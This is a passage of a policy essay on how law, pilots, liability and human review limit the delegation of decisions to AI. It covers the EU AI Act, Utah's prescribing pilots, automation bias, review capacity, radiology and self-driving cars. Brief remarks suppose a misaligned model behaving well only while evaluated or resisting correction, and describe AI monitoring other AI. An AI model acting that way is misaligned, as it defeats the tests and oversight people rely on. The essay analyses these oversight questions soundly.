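The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used. AI is high-risk, for example, when employers use it to select staff or banks use it to assess credit. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Act also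 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

Article 14 restricts delegation less than it appears to. A bank whose software rejects loan applicants automatically could satisfy it if trained staff monitor the system and can overturn its decisions. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Monitoring with the power to overturn decisions is close to the looser form of control that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, though it is unclear whether the overseers can really judge what they see.

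Most of these systems do not need a regulator's approval either. For most stand-alone uses, including hiring and credit, the developer assesses its own compliance, keeps the documentation and registers the system. An authority can investigate later and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act therefore sets requirements for developers before harm occurs, but relies on later enforcement to make them comply.

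These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The second group includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

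According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, legislators delayed the requirements so that companies would have the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. But if METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months held throughout the 16-month delay, the length of software task that agents can complete would grow about 22-fold, or about fivefold at the older doubling time of seven months. The Act also largely exempts systems put on the market before the new dates, unless their developers later change the design significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

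### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. The office may grant two extensions of a year each.

Nolla Health, a start-up, began its acne pilot on 5 October 2026. Adult patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The software then chooses from a fixed set of creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. Delegation in the strict sense begins with the next 500 patients, for whom the system issues prescriptions by itself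 and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Utah's earlier pilots allow AI only to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic's system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand, the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, and then 5–10% a month. Legion Health has a similar pilot for some psychiatric drugs.

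#### What moves a system forward

The main test is how often physicians agree with the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the standard as at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops", which are cases the system should refuse or pass to a person, such as those involving pregnant patients. A company must meet this standard before it can apply to advance. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports higher thresholds for Legion, which needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 cases and 99% on the next 1,000.

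Legion can therefore pass the first stage with up to four disagreements. A system that truly disagreed with physicians 3% of the time would still pass about one time in eight, by luck. It would almost never pass the second stage, which allows about ten disagreements in 1,000 cases, but that test comes after the prescriptions have gone out.

Rare errors are harder to catch. The table assumes one prescription per patient and a system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions. The last column gives the highest error rate consistent with observing no dangerous mistakes, at 95% confidence.

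| Stage | Prescriptions | Chance of seeing no dangerous mistake | Error rate still plausible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first | 100 | 90% | 3% |
| Doctronic and Legion, first | 250 | 78% | 1.2% |
| Nolla, second | 500 | 61% | 0.6% |
| Doctronic and Legion, second | 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |

These numbers are tolerable for acne cream, where a dangerous mistake is unlikely, but they would be poor evidence for a drug that can kill. The state seems to have noticed a version of this problem. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. The revised terms require 250 for each group of medicines. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

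Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure. Physicians disagree with each other, so some disagreements are not evidence against the software, and a system that copied a bad habit common among physicians would score well. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. The nature of the remaining disagreements matters more than the percentage, since prescribing a few needlessly strong creams would be less worrying than missing one pregnancy. Doctronic's agreement, however, requires physicians to assess the reasoning and the medical history as well as the result.

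#### Whether the stages run backwards

The office's published rules require a company to report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system then loses its authority to prescribe alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The state can also end a pilot at any time, for any reason.

A gradual decline is less likely to trigger this. Suppose a system issues 5,000 prescriptions a month, physicians check a tenth of them, and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The monthly sample would contain about ten errors instead of five. An alarm set at ten errors would go off by chance about once every 30 months if the rate were still 1%, and would detect the doubling in its first month only about half the time. Several months of samples would make the increase clear, but by then the system would have made hundreds of errors.

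Returning to full review also requires enough doctors. A company that has cut its reviewers to the number needed for a 10% sample would need ten times as many to check everything, or it would have to turn most patients away. Finding enough reviewers is easy for 600 patients. If a system handled most of a state's renewals, regulators would be under great pressure to keep it running, and returning to full review might not be a practical option. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same loss of spare human capacity across the whole economy.

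#### Who can stop a pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for an immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot in a letter to the state on 20 April, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents were rated as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk when the software's decisions were compared with those of supervising clinicians.

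The campaign group Public Citizen objects to the staged design itself, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is accurate, but the pilots reduce review on purpose, to find out whether continuous review is still worth having. A better criticism, which TechRepublic attributes to Mello's article, is that the state had limited evidence before the launch and needs independent evaluation and public results. The office says it now audits key figures and will send new proposals to outside evaluators.

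Federal law could still be an obstacle, because Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot started. A requirement for approval limits the use of AI only if the responsible agency enforces it, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled no plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, even though federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions.

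### General-purpose models in the United States

No American law requires federal approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. If an auditor found that a company was ignoring its own safety rules, publicity or a worried board could force a change. But breaking these commitments would not be illegal, and they do not cover the firms that use the companies' models.

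Three proposed bills, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, would go further than the accord. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which also contains the liability clause for unintended actions, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a model it found dangerous.

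Approving a model is different from approving its use for a particular decision. The FDA asks whether software can diagnose one disease in one type of clinic. A regulator reviewing a general-purpose model could test whether it helps people make weapons or resists correction, but could hardly test it for every job a customer might give it. Once the model was on the market, an insurer could use it to reject claims and a property company could use it to sort repair requests, without needing further permission under these bills. Some firms might even delegate more decisions because they took the approval as a sign that the model was safe for their purpose.

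A law requiring approval before release would be most useful against the failures that liability and insurance handle worst. One misaligned model used by thousands of firms could do more damage than its developer could pay for, and insurers have good reason to exclude such damage from coverage. A regulator who found the fault before release could keep it out of all those firms. This depends on tests that a misaligned model cannot pass by behaving well only while it is being evaluated. Approval before release could also come too late to prevent harm within the developer itself, where, as at OpenAI, agents may already do much of the research. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to notice problems there.

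### How much approval slows delegation

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats regulation as one of the main reasons that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They also cite credible concerns about "runaway bureaucracy". Their evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 applications that still rely mostly on decades-old statistical methods. Even random forests, a machine-learning technique from around 2000, are rare among them.

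Approval requirements probably did not cause this lag. American law generally has no equivalent of FDA clearance for software that predicts crime or child maltreatment, and agencies adopted the old regressions without such clearance.

Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool without FDA clearance. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it independently in 2021, it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients and still missed most of those with sepsis. The case supports the view that approval is worth having, because a good review might have caught the fault. The review would have had to require results from hospitals outside the developer's control, just as the IDx-DR trial tested that system in clinics its developer did not control. The FDA first authorised an AI diagnostic tool for sepsis in 2024, years after hospitals had begun to rely on Epic's.

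Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments can regulate new uses of AI as they appear. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers. This suggests that regulators can learn from accidents, but the curbs came after the harm, and programs went on trading without anyone approving each order.

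Elsewhere the barriers are getting lower. A 2022 change in the law lets manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, then update its software within that plan without a new submission. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have schemes for temporary waivers, according to Hooper Lundy, and Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal one in 2025 with waivers of up to ten years. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has drafted a *Clinical AI Services Act*. It would exempt software that only advises a licensed professional, and create an advisory board for "autonomous clinical practice".

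Utah gives a rough idea of the timescale. In January 2026 it announced a pilot for renewing prescriptions, and by October it had one for issuing new ones. Each pilot covers one product and a narrow set of conditions, and can last at most three years, including extensions. If every disease and every company needed its own pilot, physicians would keep making most medical decisions for a long time. But the office runs the pilots to learn which rules the state should change, and once the legislature changes a rule, the next company may not need a pilot.

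## The requirement that a named person be responsible

Even when a regulator would let software make a decision, a hospital, court or bank may want a person to answer for it. Physicians sign prescriptions, lawyers sign court filings, and licensed engineers seal drawings. British banks must name the senior manager who answers to the regulator for each part of the business. If a decision goes badly, investigators can ask this person what they knew and why they went ahead. A professional body can then discipline them or bar them from the profession, which also stops them from repeating the mistake for another employer.

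Losing a licence punishes the person responsible, while damages often do not, because a company pays them with its shareholders' or its insurer's money. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, and the engineers had approved its drawings without checking that the new connection would hold. They argued that engineers customarily left such details to the fabricator, but they lost their Missouri licences. In 2023 a British regulator fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration, though the bank had relied on a supplier to carry it out.

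Software has no licence or career to lose, so a rule that a named person must be responsible keeps a human involved in the decision. How much this slows delegation depends on what that person does before approving the decision. A clinic saves little by letting software choose a drug if a doctor still has to examine the patient before signing the prescription. If she can sign in two seconds, the clinic saves nearly all the cost of her time, and the software has in effect made the decision.

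### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the usual way of assigning blame does not work for learning machines. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour. The manufacturer therefore answers for a faulty design, and the operator for careless use. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that nobody wrote or can foresee, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

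The main reply is that a rule can assign responsibility even where nobody had that kind of control. Employers are already held responsible for wrongs they did not commit. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could similarly agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a military robot did. The officer's consent is meant to make the arrangement fair. This justification works for an officer who can decline the post, but it is weaker for a junior nurse whose manager tells her to sign off software's recommendations.

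A rule that makes a named person responsible may provide only someone to blame, or it may provide someone who can change the outcome. A legislature can pass such a rule quickly, but the named person can change the outcome only if she has time, information and the authority to say no. If she could lose her licence, she has a reason to demand all three before she accepts the role. The requirement slows delegation to AI if she can refuse the role and her employer cannot easily replace her. If another signer is always available, the employer can get a signature without giving the signer much power to change the outcome.

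### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how this requirement goes wrong in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, fits much of this description. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge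 the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame because she could have braked, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car that usually needed no help, a job people do badly. The jury in the Tesla case spread the blame more widely, holding the driver mostly at fault but also making the company pay.

The law often creates roles for people in algorithmic decisions without much thought about what they can do. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) analysed how the law affects whether firms and others keep a "human in the loop", meaning an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. Some laws require one, and a few prohibit it. Others encourage it indirectly, because adding a person lets a firm escape stricter regulation, reduces its liability or makes the decision harder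 to challenge. The law can also discourage human involvement through liability rules and duties to clients, or by not mentioning it, which leaves a firm free to save money by leaving people out.

European data protection law shows how a firm can exploit such a rule. The law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect people, so a lender could try to escape it by having an employee confirm each computer-generated score. The EU's top court made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

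Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices that an algorithm lacks some human ability, adds a human, and assumes that the pair will have the strengths of both. The article distinguishes nine roles the person might have, with different requirements. Someone there to correct errors needs time and data, someone there to protect the dignity of the people affected has to listen to them, and someone there to slow the process down can succeed by being slow. The article lists accountability separately from error correction, and a person can fill the accountability role without correcting any errors.

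Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Few agencies could produce that evidence today, so his rule would probably slow delegation more than the policies he criticises do. By his standard, the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would be worth little until someone had tested whether the overseers can do what it expects of them.

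### Whether reviewers catch errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

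| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column works as a rough catch rate. The review calculation at the start used a catch rate of 50%, and only the very experienced radiologists came close to that. For a decision with a 1% chance of a $10,000 error, a reviewer who catches 20% of errors saves $20 on average, which is what the review costs.

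The middle column contains a problem that the calculation left out. Even the best readers departed from a correct suggestion about 18% of the time. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the machine's errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct outputs, the error rate after review is

*p′* = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

With a 1% error rate and a 45.5% catch rate, review increases the total number of errors if the reviewer spoils more than about one correct output in 220. Many of the departures in the experiment may have been small differences of opinion about a graded scale, so the experiment doesn't show that radiologists do more harm than good. But as a machine improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

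The experiment has other limits. The researchers invented the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, because the reader has less reason to stay alert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Participants were far more likely to make an accurate decision when the AI's advice was correct, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

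Evidence from public administration is less alarming. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how closely people followed advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Neither the two groups of citizens (605 and 904 people) nor the 1,345 civil servants deferred more to the algorithm. But they may have deferred to the human expert just as readily, so the result doesn't show that they checked the algorithm's advice well. The civil servants also took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to police childcare benefits, which may have made them warier than usual.

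A clinical trial also found less deference than the laboratory results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot with those of physicians who did not. A classifier was barely better than chance at telling the notes apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. The analysis did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the physicians caught.

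#### When review works

Review works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, and a programmer can run a test. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. Asking the software to explain its output does not reliably solve this, because an explanation can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

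The reviewer also needs information the software lacks. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A physician who has examined the patient can therefore add more than one who sees only the file the software has already processed.

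An organisation can measure its reviewers as well as its software. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. A bank could similarly plant bad loan decisions among those its reviewers check. It could also make reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's, but they would then be doing the whole job themselves, and the bank would save little by automating it.

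### Review as a limited quantity

Suppose an AI system produces *N* outputs a day and a proper check takes *t* minutes. With *k* reviewers, each spending *H* minutes a day on checks, the share of outputs they can check properly is

*k* · *H* / (*N* · *t*)

Ten reviewers working six hours each can give 240 outputs 15 minutes apiece. If output doubles to 480, the same staff can check half the outputs for 15 minutes each or all of them for 7.5 minutes each. The table assumes that 1% of outputs contain an error and that each 15 minutes of checking catches half of the detectable errors that remain, so a 7.5-minute check catches 29% of detectable errors.

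| Arrangement | Errors made per day | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 outputs, 15 minutes each | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 480 outputs, 7.5 minutes each | 4.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 480 outputs, 15 minutes on a random half | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 480 outputs, 15 minutes on a half containing 80% of errors | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 480 outputs, ten more reviewers | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

If a firm halves the time for each check without adding staff or finding a way to pick out the risky cases, output doubles and missed errors roughly triple. To keep missed errors at 1.2 a day with the shorter checks, the system's error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.35%. A firm whose software is improving that fast could reasonably accept shorter checks, but its named reviewers would still be responsible for twice as many decisions, with less time to understand each one.

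#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

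The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, because more people were also contributing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so, given the growth in volume, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

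The reduction in human review did not visibly damage the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many quick fixes. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss problems that build slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain, so they rule out little beyond a sudden drop in quality. The change in review may well have been sensible, but it is still awkward for the sceptics' argument, because when reviewers ran short, the company cut human review rather than output. It was free to do so because no law required a named person to approve each change.

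Review has declined elsewhere too, though less evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few very active people. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before AI agents were in use, so these people already worked with less review than others.

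#### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), its creator describes converting it to another language, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer supervising the work, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times. At peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute. A reviewer reading carefully at a brisk 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours to read one minute of that output, and 63 working weeks to read the roughly one million lines that the finished change added.

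Two separate copies of Claude reviewed every line, seeing only the proposed code and looking for reasons it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read much of the code beside the original. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it. Bun's existing tests, which include over a million individual checks on some systems, then had to pass on every platform. The team later found 19 new faults and fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, and a tired human reader could easily have missed them too.

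Conditions were unusually good because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests worked in either language. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had reasons to present the project well. The project still shows that a person can be responsible for a program without reviewing every line. Sumner had not read every line, but he merged the program when he could have refused, and he answers for the result.

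### Lawyers and invented citations

Court filings offer the best-documented test of whether personal responsibility makes people check an AI's work. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents, even if another person or an AI drafted it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case was widely reported, so almost all American lawyers must have known of the danger afterwards.

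Many filed invented citations anyway. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings that deal with such material. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, who have no licence at stake. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American cases involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to then.

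The usual penalty is modest. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a financial one, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that about 28% of incidents ended in a warning and 19% in a fine. If a lawyer could bill $600 for the two hours she needs to check a brief's citations, a $3,000 penalty makes checking financially worthwhile only if skipping it raises her chance of being penalised by at least 20 percentage points. A suspension that cost her $100,000 would lower that threshold to 0.6 points. Courts have begun to suspend lawyers, including one who was suspended in June 2026 from practising before a federal appeal court for six months.

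People can also sign documents they had little chance to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken conduct rules over false citations. The judge fined two of them $3,000 and spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility. Sparing him was kinder than making him a moral crumple zone, but his name on the filing had not protected anyone from the false citations.

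The number of cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. If Charlotin is right, the technology reduced cases more than the threat of punishment did. The fall may also partly reflect a delay in finding recent rulings and a change in the kind of error. A federal appeal court observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These take longer to check than an invented case.

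None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI and check its work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates reported using AI in their jobs, up from 80% the year before. A few hundred lawyers in court rulings is a small number compared with use on that scale, and the duty to check probably prevents many more mistakes than reach a judge. The duty has not kept lawyers from using AI, and some came to treat their signature as a formality.

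### Control without approving every action

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most useful control of AI to fall between two extremes. One is having a person approve every action, which they concede tends to become rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe rival. The other is leaving safety decisions entirely to the AI while it runs.

This middle ground includes audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs. It also includes fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, for example by switching it to a fixed rule. The essay also suggests using simpler, more dependable AI systems to supervise more capable ones. These measures save human attention for the cases that need it, as in the fourth row of the capacity table.

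Automatic cut-outs work only if something measurable changes when the system goes wrong. A cut-out can stop a trading program that loses $1 million in a minute, but it would not catch a hiring program that slightly favours the wrong applicants every day, because no single day looks unusual. Periodic audits suit that problem better, provided the auditors know what a good decision would have been.

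These methods also change what the responsible person answers for. A physician who signs each prescription can be responsible only for as many patients as she has time to see, but an officer who answers for a whole system, as TSB's did, can be responsible for any number of decisions. The need for a responsible person then no longer limits how many decisions the organisation delegates. The officer may still have real power to change the outcome, because one order can stop every copy of a faulty model at once.

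## Sectors that these requirements protect and sectors they leave exposed

American rules require at least two pilots in the cockpit of an airliner, but the airline can let software change the price of every seat several times a day without anyone approving the new fares. Restraints on delegation can therefore range from strong to almost absent within one company, and the sceptics' argument may hold for some sectors but not others.

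### What makes the restraints strong

Much of the difference between protected and exposed sectors comes from five features of the decision, including whether there is an identifiable victim and how quickly the harm appears. A passenger hurt in a crash knows who hurt her and can sue, while a job applicant rejected by software may never find out. Investigators can trace a crash to its cause within months, and insurers can change their prices the following year. If the harm takes a decade to appear, neither the victim nor the insurer has much evidence to use.

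Restraints are stronger where the deployer needs a licence, because an authority can revoke it without waiting for anyone to win damages. They are also stronger where the deployer bears the loss, so that *φ* in the review calculation is close to 1, and where mistakes cannot be reversed cheaply. If they can be, a firm can let software act and correct the errors later, but otherwise only a check beforehand helps.

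The table scores eleven sectors on each feature from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The scores are rough judgments and don't come from a published source. Adding them up treats the features as equally important, which is doubtful.

| Sector | Identifiable victim | Quick harm | Licence to lose | Deployer bears loss | Irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flying | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
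| Driverless taxis | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Radiology | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Share trading | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Armed forces | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Welfare agencies | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Hiring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Software inside firms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Pricing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AI development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Social media feeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

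Some of these scores are debatable. Driverless taxis get only 1 for a licence because American states differ widely in what permission they require. Trading gets 1 for irreversibility because exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously mistaken prices.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most. A decade later, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, 7,469 positions were open, a fifth of them for more than 60 days. The economist Joshua Gans cites a record 1,208 training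 places in 2025.

Hinton's technical forecast has held up better than his advice. Knowable Magazine describes AI that matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, yet expects the profession to grow by 26% or more over three decades. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis.

Radiologists' jobs may have survived partly because radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and partly because the number of scans keeps rising. Caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which modelled the job task by task, found that growth in imaging would probably offset AI's productivity gains and that job losses were unlikely within five years.

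Rising demand explains why hospitals still employ radiologists, but restraints on delegation better explain why radiologists still have to read the scans. A staff shortage alone should push hospitals to let software finish the easy ones. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that dropped this review would lose its fee for those patients, which could easily exceed the cost of the radiologist's time. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, adds that regulators and other insurers sometimes require a human too, and that the models perform worse outside tests. Both law and unreliability are keeping radiologists in place, and the employment figures don't show how much each contributes.

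In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that tuberculosis screening programmes could use software in place of a human reader for chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. Patients whom the software flags then have a laboratory test, which catches false alarms. In many countries with few radiologists, the alternative to software was no reading at all. European regulators have also cleared a program, ChestLink, to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists' position in America thus owes something to American institutions as well as to the difficulty of the work.

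A physician's signature may also mean less than it used to. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which over ten hours is three or four minutes each. His company now sells software that writes the conclusions of radiologists' reports and saves them close to an hour a shift. A physician still does the final read, but she signs a judgment that software partly drafted.

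The radiology profession is setting terms for using AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that on 1 December the American College of Radiology launched what it calls the world's first accreditation for radiology facilities that use AI.

### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars face nearly all of these restraints, and some companies did not survive them. Arizona suspended Uber's testing in 2018 after one of the company's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg. Two years later, Uber sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

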